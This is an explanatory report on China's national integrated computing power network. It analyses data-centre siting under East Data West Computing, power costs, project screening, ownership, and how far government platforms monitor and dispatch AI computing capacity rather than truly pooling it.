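# Whether China's national computing power network pools computing capacity or only schedules it

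## What the network is and what pooling would mean

The national integrated computing power network is a Chinese government project to link data centres across the country, so that a user in one place can find and use computing capacity in another. It includes the data centres, the long-distance lines between them, common technical standards, and online platforms that track capacity and match it to customers. The project grew out of East Data West Computing, a programme the government launched in 2022 to steer new data centres towards eight regions. Several of these are in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, while most customers are in the east. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, lists the network among the country's new infrastructure.

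The network connects scattered data centres with fast lines so that people can use them as needed. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that it moves data and computing tasks, not "computing power" as such. For example, a hospital's scans travel to a data centre with free chips, which process them and send back the result. Officials and state media often compare the network to the electricity supply. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature, Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, says that using computing should be as convenient as using electricity. The comparison is misleading on one point. Power stations feed a common grid and their output adds up, so a city can draw more than any single station produces. Whether the capacity of many data centres adds up in this way depends on how closely they are connected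 and who controls them.

### Chips, jobs and the official measure

AI models run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers measure a chip's speed in arithmetic operations per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and 1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. China's official statistic for AI, intelligent computing capacity, is the sum of the nominal speeds of the country's accelerators at 16-bit precision (FP16), a number format that gives up some exactness for speed. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the total had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. If a typical chip runs at 0.5 PFLOPS (a round number, for illustration only), that is about 4.4 million chips.

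Older capacity figures are not directly comparable with newer ones. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the East Data West Computing target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS of national capacity at FP32. FP32 is a 32-bit format that is more precise but slower than FP16, so a chip scores lower on it. The difference between 300 and 2,185 therefore reflects both real growth and a change in number format.

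Accelerators do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips produce a model by passing over a huge body of data repeatedly and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so companies normally wire them closely together at one site as a single cluster. Fine-tuning is a light form of training that adapts an existing model with a smaller body of data. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. Each request is small and independent of the others, so any site that holds a copy of the model can serve it.

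Training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end accelerators, with capacity in the EFLOPS range, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. A centre in the 100-PFLOPS range is enough for inference, or for training and fine-tuning models of around ten billion parameters or fewer. Ten 100-PFLOPS centres have the same official capacity as one 1-EFLOPS cluster, but they cannot train a large foundation model from scratch.

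The official measure adds up the chips' rated speeds, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one, and 10,000 chips in one hall count as much as 10,000 spread across a hundred towns. This is its main weakness for judging whether capacity is pooled.

### The bodies involved

No single organisation owns or runs the network. The main participants are these:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, drew up East Data West Computing with other agencies and oversees infrastructure planning.
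- The National Data Administration (NDA), which began work under the NDRC in 2023, coordinates the programme and is building a national platform for monitoring and dispatch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and has its own scheme for connecting computing providers.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, works out the architecture for that scheme.
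- The three state telecom carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, own the long-distance lines and many data centres, and sell computing themselves.
- Provincial and city governments invest in data centres and run platforms of their own. The Chongqing Municipal Government, for example, counted 30,000 PFLOPS of "dispatchable" AI capacity in 2025.
- Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research laboratory in Shenzhen, hosts a test platform for national monitoring and dispatch.

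Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent own large numbers of accelerators as well, mostly for their own products and cloud customers.

With this many builders, "the network" has so far been several separate networks. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (January 2026) described the existing efforts as "strips" that each serve one industry and "blocks" that each serve one region. It listed the carriers' schemes, local platforms, the China Computing NET and the supercomputing internet as separate attempts. Users still had trouble finding capacity outside their own strip or block and sending work to it.

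### From a siting plan to national infrastructure

The policy began with the question of where to build data centres. Four agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, issued guidelines at the end of 2020, as China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* recounts, and an implementation plan followed in May 2021. Full construction began on 17 February 2022, when the government approved eight hubs (designated regions) and ten cluster areas (designated data-centre zones inside the hubs). That launch was an order to build in certain places, but dispatch and idle equipment were already concerns. Hanso quotes the NDRC in 2021 on "supporting large-scale computing power scheduling", and a ministerial plan of July 2021 set a target of 60 percent utilisation for data-centre racks.

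In December 2023 five agencies, including the NDRC and the new NDA, issued an implementing opinion that officials cite by its serial number, 1779. It made the "national integrated computing power network" a goal in its own right. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports that by the end of 2025 the country was to have the outline of a comprehensive computing infrastructure, with more than 60 percent of new capacity in the hubs. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reports that the agencies also had to ensure that green energy supplied at least 80 percent of the computing centres' power. These targets concern the location and power supply of data centres, so China could meet them all without sending any computing jobs from one province to another.

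In May 2025 MIIT issued an action plan on interconnecting computing power, *算力互联互通行动计划*. By 2026 it wanted common standards, identifiers and rules, as well as national, regional and industry platforms with the leading computing companies' public capacity connected to them. By 2028 public computing across the country should be largely connected in a standard way. "Public" seems to mean capacity that a provider offers to outside customers, whoever owns it, which excludes chips a company keeps for its own use. MIIT describes the approach as market-led with government promotion, and as connecting first and forming a network afterwards. The rules are to cover how providers join, accept jobs and leave.

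MIIT's commentary *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* describes interconnection in fairly modest terms, as capacity that users can query, communicate with and call on. Progress on the structure has been quick. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026) confirms that the national node exists and invites bids for industry nodes beneath it. Xinhua counted 17 approved regional nodes by September 2026.

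The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) raised the network to the level of national planning. Its entry on the network calls for a platform to monitor and dispatch computing, and for standards on "pooling, grid connection, monitoring, operation and dispatch". The plan's passages on the network mention pooling (池化) only here, as a subject for technical standards. In cloud computing, pooling means specifically that software treats a set of machines as a common stock and hands out portions of it. A separate chapter calls for the government to strengthen national monitoring and dispatch, have the market build and operate computing facilities, and study the case for "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. The plan sets no numerical target for the network and no date other than the end of the plan in 2030, although the same list of infrastructure projects calls for 500,000 advanced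 5G base stations.

On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for stronger planning and construction of six networks: computing, water, the power grid, communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. It also called for a start on major projects that are ready. State media have since called them the "six networks". The official readout, printed in full in China Information News' *中共中央政治局召开会议 分析研究当前经济形势和经济工作* (2026), covers the decision in one sentence, which is in the paragraph on domestic demand and sets no deadline.

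The NDRC expects investment in the six networks to exceed 7 trillion yuan (about a trillion dollars) in 2026 alone, according to *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展“压舱石* (2026), though that estimate does not separate computing from dams and pipes. Trivium China's *State media touts new “six networks” infrastructure framing* (2026) treats the phrase as a new name for investment priorities, and the wording of the readout fits that reading well. The decision gave the computing network higher status and a better claim on funds but did not settle how the network should work. In June the NDRC said that guidelines with annual tasks and milestones would follow soon, according to 中国政府网's *A 1-Minute Guide to China’s “Six Networks* (2026).

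### Six functions under one name

Descriptions of the network tend to confuse one ability with another. Xinhua's September report says a national service platform is meant "to centrally pool the nation's computing resources", but the figures it gives for users, products and monitoring records describe a marketplace and a measuring system. A hypothetical pair of data centres helps to distinguish the abilities.

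One centre is in Gansu, in the west, and belongs to a city-owned company. The other is near Shanghai and belongs to a private cloud company. Each has 5,000 accelerators of the same type. The Gansu centre has 3,500 idle and the one near Shanghai has 500 idle. The rest are busy.

Suppose first that both owners send data on their chips to a national platform every hour. An official in Beijing can now see that 4,000 of their 10,000 accelerators are idle, but cannot rent the idle chips or start a program on them. This is monitoring, which means collecting data on where capacity is and how busy it is. Deng Qing of Peng Cheng Laboratory told People's Daily that monitoring serves as the network's "eyes" and has to come before efficient dispatch. That order is reasonable, but a platform could collect data for years without anyone sending a job through it.

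Next, the Gansu company lists 2,000 idle chips on an online marketplace at a price per chip-hour. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips for a week compares offers, signs a contract and uploads its data. The owner decides what to sell and the customer decides where to buy. Monitoring doesn't create this trade, since the Shanghai company may report every chip it has and list none of them. The marketplace doesn't need monitoring either, because a catalogue works without live data. Xinhua's figure of more than 2,000 computing products on the national marketplace is a count of catalogue entries, so it doesn't show how many chips those entries cover or how many have been rented.

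In dispatch, a platform chooses the data centre for the customer. The start-up gives the platform its job, a budget and a deadline. Because Shanghai has only 500 chips free, the platform sends the job to Gansu, copies the data and program there, starts the work and returns the result. Many English sources call this scheduling. Dispatch requires far more of the owners than a listing does. They have to let outside software start jobs on their machines, agree on billing and security, and have chips that can run the customer's program. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that a task's urgency, budget and chip type should determine where it goes.

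However well dispatch works, each job still runs entirely at one data centre. If a laboratory needs 4,000 chips for a single training run, and the monitoring screen in Beijing shows 4,000 idle chips split between two data centres, the job cannot run because neither centre has enough free chips.

To serve the laboratory without moving hardware or displacing customers, 3,500 chips in Gansu and 500 near Shanghai would have to work on the same run at the same time, which is technical aggregation. The two groups would need to keep exchanging intermediate results across the country, fast enough that neither spends most of its time waiting for the other. MIIT's interconnection plan has the related aim of training one model on clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 accelerators of mixed makes. But mixing makes of chip is a separate problem from spanning long distances, because a mixed cluster can be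 in one building. MIIT's list of research tasks for open bidding, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, covers the long-distance case with a system to manage different kinds of chips across regions, which suggests that the ministry still considered the software unfinished in 2025.

Running a chatbot from data centres in both Gansu and Shanghai requires only dispatch, because each question is a small, separate job that can be sent to either site. Two centres that share this traffic well may still be unable to train a model together.

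A simpler solution to the laboratory's problem is to put more chips in one place. If the Gansu company adds 5,000 accelerators and wires them to the idle ones, the training run fits on site and needs no link to Shanghai, marketplace or national platform. This is physical concentration, but the term covers a region as well as a site. Ten thousand chips in one Gansu data-centre zone may be spread across six buildings with six owners, in which case they still don't form a single cluster. Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a body under the NDRC, described the hubs to People's Daily as a national "reservoir" of computing power, but the chips in a hub stay with their owners, in separate halls and on separate contracts, so access to some of them doesn't give a user access to all of them.

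Administrative aggregation means that one authority can decide what the capacity of many owners is used for. In the example, an official could tell the Gansu and Shanghai companies to drop their present customers and work for the laboratory. That power comes from law, ownership or a contract that gives the state priority, and it does not require a connection between the centres. The official could give the Shanghai centre entirely to one state project and the Gansu centre to another. Conversely, the two companies could build an excellent link and train models across it together without giving the official any more say over their chips.

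The Chinese word for dispatch, *diaodu* (调度), leaves this distinction unclear. In the electricity industry, it refers to the control rooms whose instructions power stations must obey. In computing, it can mean anything from recommending a data centre to assigning one. Neither MIIT's interconnection plan nor the five-year plan's passages on computing name a body with the authority to assign an owner's chips against the owner's wishes. In June 2026, Zhang Huawei, a product manager at a state carrier, listed whether the network needs "a unified scheduling authority" among the questions still to be worked out in practice. Zhang does not write the rules, but the remark appeared in the Communist Party's main newspaper, in an article explaining the network to the public.

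So different aims call for different sets of the six functions, and achieving one function does not necessarily make the next achievable. Putting the 3,500 idle chips in Gansu to use takes monitoring, a marketplace and perhaps dispatch, but no party needs authority over another. A government that wanted one laboratory to train one very large model would need a big enough cluster at a single site and the power to reserve it, but not the rest of the network. Only technical or administrative aggregation would pool the two centres in a strong sense, by making them one machine or by putting them under one decision-maker.

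## How East Data West Computing decides where data centres go

East Data West Computing leaves the choice of site largely to the companies and local governments that build data centres. The central government names its preferred regions and screens new projects, while provinces and cities compete for builders with cheap electricity, land and subsidies. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesperson, said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in construction and that ministries would coordinate and guide it (China.com.cn, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026).

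### The eight hubs and ten cluster areas

The hub implementation plan of May 2021 was meant to balance supply with demand, coordinate data-centre policy with policy on networks, land, energy and water, and stop local governments from all rushing to build at once. The map that followed pairs regions that have customers with regions that have power. Three hubs surround the big eastern conurbations. The other five are in the west, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026).

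China Telecom was building a data-centre park in Guizhou in 2013, nine years before the launch of East Data West Computing. By 2020 it had assigned Inner Mongolia and Guizhou to backup and offline analysis, and the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing to services that need quick responses. *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (China Telecom's cloud arm, 2022) described this layout as a close match for the hubs. The company has an interest in saying so, but the dates suggest that the government partly endorsed a pattern the carriers had already begun.

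The table lists the cluster areas on Hanso's map, with the role or advantage of each hub as described in CCTV News' *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026).

| Hub | Cluster areas | Role or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves Beijing, with a one-way delay of no more than 2 milliseconds |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Wuhu sells several kinds of computing as listed products |
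| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and sends back the results |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Sends Chongqing's data 2,000 km to Xinjiang to train models |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Wind and solar power; over 85 percent green electricity |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, mild weather and naturally cool caves |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Trains large models, mainly on Chinese chips |
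| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Dry, cool air; average temperature of 8.8°C |

### The three computing-electricity zones

The NDRC now calls the layout "8+10+3". The 3 stands for zones of computing-electricity coordination, which means planning data centres and power supply together. For example, a data centre might take solar power over a dedicated line and buy wind power on a long-term contract. Li Chao did not name the three zones at the June briefing. Xinjiang is a plausible candidate. It is not a hub, but Xinjiang Daily's *算力起势* (2026) describes it as a pilot province for coordination with the same policies as the eight hubs. Qinghai is another, since a "green computing-electricity" industrial park there was approved in April 2026.

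The zones give the siting policy a second purpose, finding buyers for surplus wind and solar power. Grid operators sometimes have to curtail renewable power, meaning they turn it away because they cannot use or move it. In 2025 China used 94.3 percent of its available wind power and 94.8 percent of its solar, down from 95.9 and 96.8 percent the year before, according to Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the largest data-centre clusters are in regions with high curtailment. Ma also notes that the new five-year plan for energy treats computing as a load to connect to clean power, whereas the previous one classed data centres as "new infrastructure".

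Data centres will not absorb much of the surplus electricity in the places that have most of it. Hainan prefecture in Qinghai, where the new park is, generated 47.7 billion kWh in 2025 and used only 1.7 billion. Once all 17 of the park's registered projects are complete, they would use about 1 billion kWh a year, according to 张 (2026), in *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资*. That would be a large addition to local demand but only about 2 percent of the prefecture's output.

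Tan Hongjiang of the National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, about 6 percent of China's electricity. Direct green-power lines are still rare. Local authorities had approved 12 for computing facilities by the end of September 2026, according to 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026).

### What a western site saves

A data centre with a constant load of 10 megawatts uses 87.6 million kWh a year, so each 0.1 yuan off the price of a kWh saves 8.76 million yuan a year. Green power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kWh, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), so the annual electricity bill there would be about 30.7 million yuan.

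There is no single eastern price to compare with this, because tariffs differ by province and contract. Zhao Yizu, who manages a computing company in the Qinghai park, told Zhang that its yearly power costs are about 30 percent lower than they would be at an inland or coastal site. If Inner Mongolia has the same advantage, the price elsewhere would be about 0.50 yuan, the yearly bill there would be 43.8 million yuan, and the saving would be 13.1 million yuan a year. These figures are rough because the 0.50 yuan is inferred from one manager's estimate for another province.

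Cool air also saves money, because data centres need less electricity for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a data centre's overhead as its total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Hanso reports that the 2022 requirements were a PUE below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west, and officials in Hainan prefecture put their data centres' PUE at around 1.1. For 10 megawatts of computing equipment, lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 saves 1.5 megawatts of cooling and other overhead, or 4.6 million yuan a year at 0.35 yuan per kWh. Zhao's 30 percent may already include some of this saving.

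Subsidies can matter more than either. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity discounts of up to 50 percent to large facilities that use Chinese chips (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). If the full discount applied on top of the 0.35 yuan price, it would save the 10-megawatt centre another 15.3 million yuan a year. Hohhot, which contains the Horinger cluster area, also sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI and has set up a 3-billion-yuan industry fund (廉, 2026). Some of this support brings in builders rather than customers, so Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment.

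The cost of long-distance lines reduces the savings. Hanso puts the rent for a private line carrying 1 gigabit per second at about 160,000 yuan a month, or 1.92 million yuan a year. Seven such lines would cost slightly more than the 13.1 million yuan saved on power. A company that sends large amounts of data back and forth all day may therefore gain nothing by moving west, while one that uploads a data set once and leaves it there could keep most of the savings.

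Electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs, according to research that Dagong cites, so a 30 percent cut in the power bill would lower operating costs by roughly a fifth. But operating costs exclude the purchase of the chips. Zhao's company is investing 700 million yuan in a centre with 4,590 PFLOPS. If that centre drew about 10 megawatts (the company has not published the figure), it would save 13.1 million yuan a year, or about 2 percent of the investment. A year of idle chips could easily cost the owner more than the cheap power saves.

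### Which jobs can move west

Distance adds latency, the time data take to travel from one point to another. Light in an optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, and switches and detours add to that. CCTV News summarises the official division of labour as urgent jobs in the east and slow jobs in the west. For example, drones over Shenzhen need their routes calculated in real time, while backups, film rendering and the analysis of old records can wait.

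Training a large model can tolerate network delay between the customer and the data centre, because the chips' constant exchange of results takes place inside the data centre. The customer sends the data and waits days or weeks for the finished model, so a delay of 20 milliseconds makes no difference. Latency is also a weak reason to keep chatbots in the east, because a user who waits two seconds for an answer won't notice another 20 milliseconds. The 20-millisecond target matters most for services that need many quick exchanges, such as some financial systems.

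Evidence conflicts on whether the western sites meet the government's target of latency of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. In July 2025, a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many facilities, especially in the remote west, still fell short. But Li Chao of the NDRC said that by the end of 2025, 145 trunk cables served the hubs, and latency was below 20 milliseconds both between the hubs and from every province to them.

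Some of the difference may be progress over those months, but the two statements are also about different things. The NDRC's figure covers the network between provinces and hubs, while the project manager was talking about individual facilities, which may have slow local connections or lie outside the hubs. If the official figure really covers every province, it must also be for one direction only. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is more than 3,000 km from the Shaoguan cluster area in Guangdong, so even along a perfectly straight cable, a signal would take over 15 milliseconds to get there and over 30 for the round trip, which is the delay a user waiting for a reply experiences.

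Inner Mongolia is close enough to Beijing to host most interactive services, with a latency of at most 5 milliseconds according to China Daily. Latency depends on cable routes as well as distance. Hanso describes data from Qingyang travelling west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, before heading east. Gansu has since worked on its connections, and Gansu Daily's *甘肃获批建设国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026) describes latency rings of 1, 3, 7 and 14 milliseconds around the hub.

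For several years, the slow jobs that went west were mostly storage. A Beijing telecommunications association found that many western data centres stored data rather than computing with it, and analysts began to speak of "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Tao still described many western sites similarly in November 2025, but that description no longer fits the leading cluster areas. According to 廉, AI computing makes up 96 percent of Hohhot's 125,000 PFLOPS, and CCTV reports that Qingyang provides more than a quarter of the country's computing for independent large models.

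### How the NDRC screens new projects

In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres, after a three-year boom had left many of them short of customers. Reuters reported rapid growth in local construction, citing procurement documents that showed state investment in computing centres rising from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Cancellations also rose, from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025.

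The assessment led to closer scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025. The NDRC also barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. According to a person familiar with the matter, its criteria for other projects include a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum utilisation rate, but neither the source nor the NDRC has given the thresholds.

Requiring a purchase agreement makes the builder find a customer before construction starts, which addresses the main fault of the boom. A project manager told Reuters that investors had been building data centres expecting government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the capacity. But an agreement with such a buyer could satisfy the rule without showing any independent demand. The utilisation test has a different weakness for new projects, because the authorities have only a forecast to judge until the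 centre is built.

The screening is also in tension with another policy. Tao reports that the central government endorses building "moderately ahead" of demand and encourages local governments to build faster. The two policies are compatible if planners allow early construction in the hubs and refuse it in small towns, and the ban on small local projects fits that approach. Without the thresholds, though, it is hard to tell how strict the NDRC has been.

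### Who invests and who owns

The hubs have many owners. At Horinger, Hanso lists investments by Huawei, the three state carriers and three state banks. Alibaba is in Zhangjiakou, Tencent in Ningxia and Guizhou, and Amazon Web Services in Ningxia. Hanso cites analysts who consider the state-owned carriers the leading participants because they supply both data centres and network lines. Outside the hubs, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, towns and companies, was responsible for 37 data centres in 2025 and was building ten more.

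Private companies are also investing heavily. Direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024. Two years later, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily. The later figure may not be directly comparable, since it could include money promised but not yet spent, but investment has almost certainly accelerated. Ma suggests that the big technology companies also rely on state-backed data centres about as much as on their own, which would help to explain why they spend far less on construction than American technology companies do.

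Some hubs now extend beyond their own borders. The Chongqing Municipal Government's plan of June 2026 invites computing companies to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base on market terms. The base's customers and political sponsor are in Chongqing, while its chips and power supply are in Xinjiang, which was not one of the original hub regions.

The hubs reportedly held over 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity in March 2026. The NDRC's June briefing gave a national total of 1.882 million PFLOPS for that month but no breakdown by hub, so the share remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the hubs held about 1.5 million PFLOPS. Gansu's hub had more than 215,000 PFLOPS by September, nearly 10 percent of the national total, according to Gansu Daily.

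Even a share of 80 percent would measure only where the chips are. According to Xinwen Lianbo, more than 30 data centres were under construction within a three-kilometre radius at Horinger in June 2026. Latency is negligible at that distance, and laying fibre between the buildings would be cheap. But the chips would still belong to separate owners, and a bank that bought servers for its own work may not want to run outside programs on them. Putting the machines in one place only makes them easier to connect later, if their owners agree.

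### The reported 2-trillion-yuan plan

A larger role for the state could change this pattern of ownership. On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres and make sure they were connected. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The 2 trillion yuan would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, and excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

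Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. That projection accounts for the headline number, but not for the carriers' role or the 80 percent requirement. In November 2025, Tao had already described a stricter rule under which data centres with government support must use only domestic chips, so an 80 percent minimum would loosen the requirement for those centres.

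The government has not confirmed the plan. The closest official statement came on 31 July 2026, when the NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, as Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports. This figure is a forecast, not a state budget. 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) quotes Jiang's Chinese wording, which attributes the estimate to "relevant institutions" and says that companies would do most of the investing. The 2-trillion-yuan and 4-trillion-yuan totals could both be right if private spending makes up the difference, but neither account of Jiang's remarks mentions a 2-trillion-yuan state programme or a quota for domestic technology.

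If the plan goes ahead as reported, a few state-controlled companies would run a much larger share of China's AI capacity. Officials who wanted to redirect that capacity would deal with fewer owners, although each company would still have its own customers and contracts. Private companies' data centres would remain outside the programme, and according to Bloomberg it is unclear how the state network would work alongside them.

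## What the national monitoring platforms can see

China has two separate government platforms for monitoring computing capacity. The NDRC and the NDA have one at Peng Cheng Laboratory, and MIIT runs the other with CAICT. On 12 September 2026, People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) reported that over 60 percent of national capacity was under unified monitoring. A day later, Xinhua reported from an industry conference that China had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide. Both reports can be true, because the first is about capacity on the NDRC's platform and the second is about provinces connected to MIIT's.

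### The test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory

The NDRC and NDA still call their system a "test and verification" platform. A screen at the laboratory shows staff where AI computing capacity is, how heavily it is loaded and how much of it is in use. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the system covers the ten cluster areas and some places outside the hubs. Outsiders see only the totals that officials release.

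In spring 2026 the platform monitored 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72 percent of the national total. The hubs reportedly held more than 80 percent of the total at the time. If both figures are right, at least 8 percent of China's capacity was inside the hubs but not monitored by the platform. Some of it is probably in data centres within a hub region but outside its cluster areas.

The platform can dispatch jobs to far less capacity than it monitors. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises the NDA's annual report for 2025, which gives figures of 1,129 monitored facilities but only 110,000 PFLOPS available for dispatch. That was about 7 percent of the country's 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025.

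Official accounts describe the data as "real-time" without specifying how often it is updated. They also mention no legal duty for data centres to connect.

### MIIT's China Computing Power Platform

MIIT collects its data through provincial platforms that feed the national one. Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025) reports that the first ten provinces, including Jiangsu, Shanghai, Henan and Qinghai, joined in August 2025. By September 2026 all 31 provincial-level regions had joined. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), in the telecommunications industry's newspaper 人民邮电报, describes the monitoring as automated. The monitoring was a response to scattered facilities, slow data and the lack of a reliable national count. The data are for policymakers and regulators, while customers use a marketplace on the same platform.

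A province can connect its platform without connecting every data centre on its territory. MIIT's announcement did not give the number of data centres or the capacity the platform covers, so its coverage cannot be compared with the NDRC's 72 percent.

MIIT's national platform probably holds summaries for whole data centres, or detailed data for only some of them. It has accumulated several billion monitoring records, and the first provinces connected more than a year before the announcement. If it logged each of roughly 4.4 million accelerators once an hour, it would collect over 100 million records a day and reach several billion within three months. The total could also be low because it leaves out records that MIIT has deleted.

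The same newspaper report says that China has entered a stage of "whole-chain dispatch", but it also lists putting integrated dispatch into practice among the next steps, which is more informative. China's cabinet, the State Council, also seems to consider the work unfinished. One of its meetings that month called for stronger monitoring and dispatch of computing resources, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

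### What a data centre reports

The most detailed public description of the reporting comes from Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, which has published technical instructions for data centres that connect to its dispatch platform (*厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*, 2025). The instructions are not a national rule, and other cities may require less.

A data centre's software sends Xiamen an encrypted report every day. The report lists each accelerator's make, model and nominal speed. It also gives each customer's name, registration number and industry, and how much computing the customer rents on Nvidia chips and on Chinese ones. For each customer, it includes hourly readings of how busy the processors, memory and network connections were. A separate procedure covers contracts.

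With this information, a city official could find out that a particular start-up rents 40 PFLOPS of Nvidia chips and leaves them idle at night. But the hourly readings arrive only once a day, so the official could not use them to find a chip that is free right now.

In the instructions, Xiamen defines a data centre's "usage rate" as the share of its capacity that customers have rented. A centre with 100 PFLOPS that rents out 50 has a usage rate of 50 percent, even if its customers run nothing. A national figure based on this rate would not show how much of the rented capacity is in use, although the hourly readings would.

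Shanghai recruits data centres by agreement. In 2026 its data bureau and communications administration invited computing providers to apply as partners, in *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*. Applicants must promise to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and scale of their capacity, and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. Providers that prefer to keep their data private do not have to apply.

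The NDA does have one compulsory source, a yearly survey of data resources under China's Statistics Law. The survey rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), apply to centrally owned state companies, national laboratories, banks and larger data-service firms, among others. These organisations must report their computing capacity in TFLOPS (thousandths of a PFLOPS), and the law forbids them to refuse, delay or falsify their answers. But the answers are due by the end of February and cover the previous year, so they are already out of date for dispatch when they arrive. The law also forbids officials to use answers that identify a respondent for any purpose other than statistics, so an official could not lawfully use a bank's survey return to send it a job.

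So the legal obligation applies to the slow data, while the live data seem to depend on agreements with owners and pressure from local governments. That pressure may be considerable, especially on state-owned data centres, but is hard to measure from outside.

### How the two platforms relate

The two platforms have different sponsors, and no official account describes one as part of the other or explains how they exchange data. They probably monitor many of the same data centres, so their coverage cannot be added together, and a data centre might have to report to both.

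At the local level the division is less strict. Shanghai's invitation came jointly from the city's data bureau, which works on the NDA's programme, and its communications administration, which belongs to MIIT's system. One application covers both a municipal monitoring and dispatch platform and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. At the national level, the NDA and MIIT published the same total for March 2026, which suggests they share at least some statistics.

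MIIT's scheme for connecting computing providers will produce more data. Under the construction plan for its nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, providers register their capacity and receive an identifier for it. Gateways use these identifiers to collect real-time operating data from the providers, the platforms and the applications that use them. This could eventually give MIIT better real-time information than the provincial totals do, but only about capacity that its owners have registered.

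### Coverage is growing more slowly than capacity

By 28 August 2026 the NDRC's platform monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS at FP16, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That was 80,000 PFLOPS, or 6 percent, more than in the spring. Meanwhile, the national total rose 16 percent, from 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March to 2,185 at the end of June.

Dividing 1,450 EFLOPS by 2,185 gives a share of 66 percent. The true share in August must have been lower, unless construction stopped in July and August. If capacity kept growing by about 100 EFLOPS a month, the total would have been nearly 2,400 by the end of August and the share about 61 percent. The "over 60 percent" that People's Daily reported in September fits this estimate well.

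The capacity that the platform does not monitor grew from about 510 EFLOPS in the spring to at least 735 in August. The most likely reason is a delay between when a data centre opens and when it connects to the platform. The remaining owners may also be harder to recruit, for example because they are private companies that use their chips for their own products. Officials have not published a list of the owners that have not connected, so there is no good way to tell which reason matters more. If delay is the main cause, coverage should recover when construction slows.

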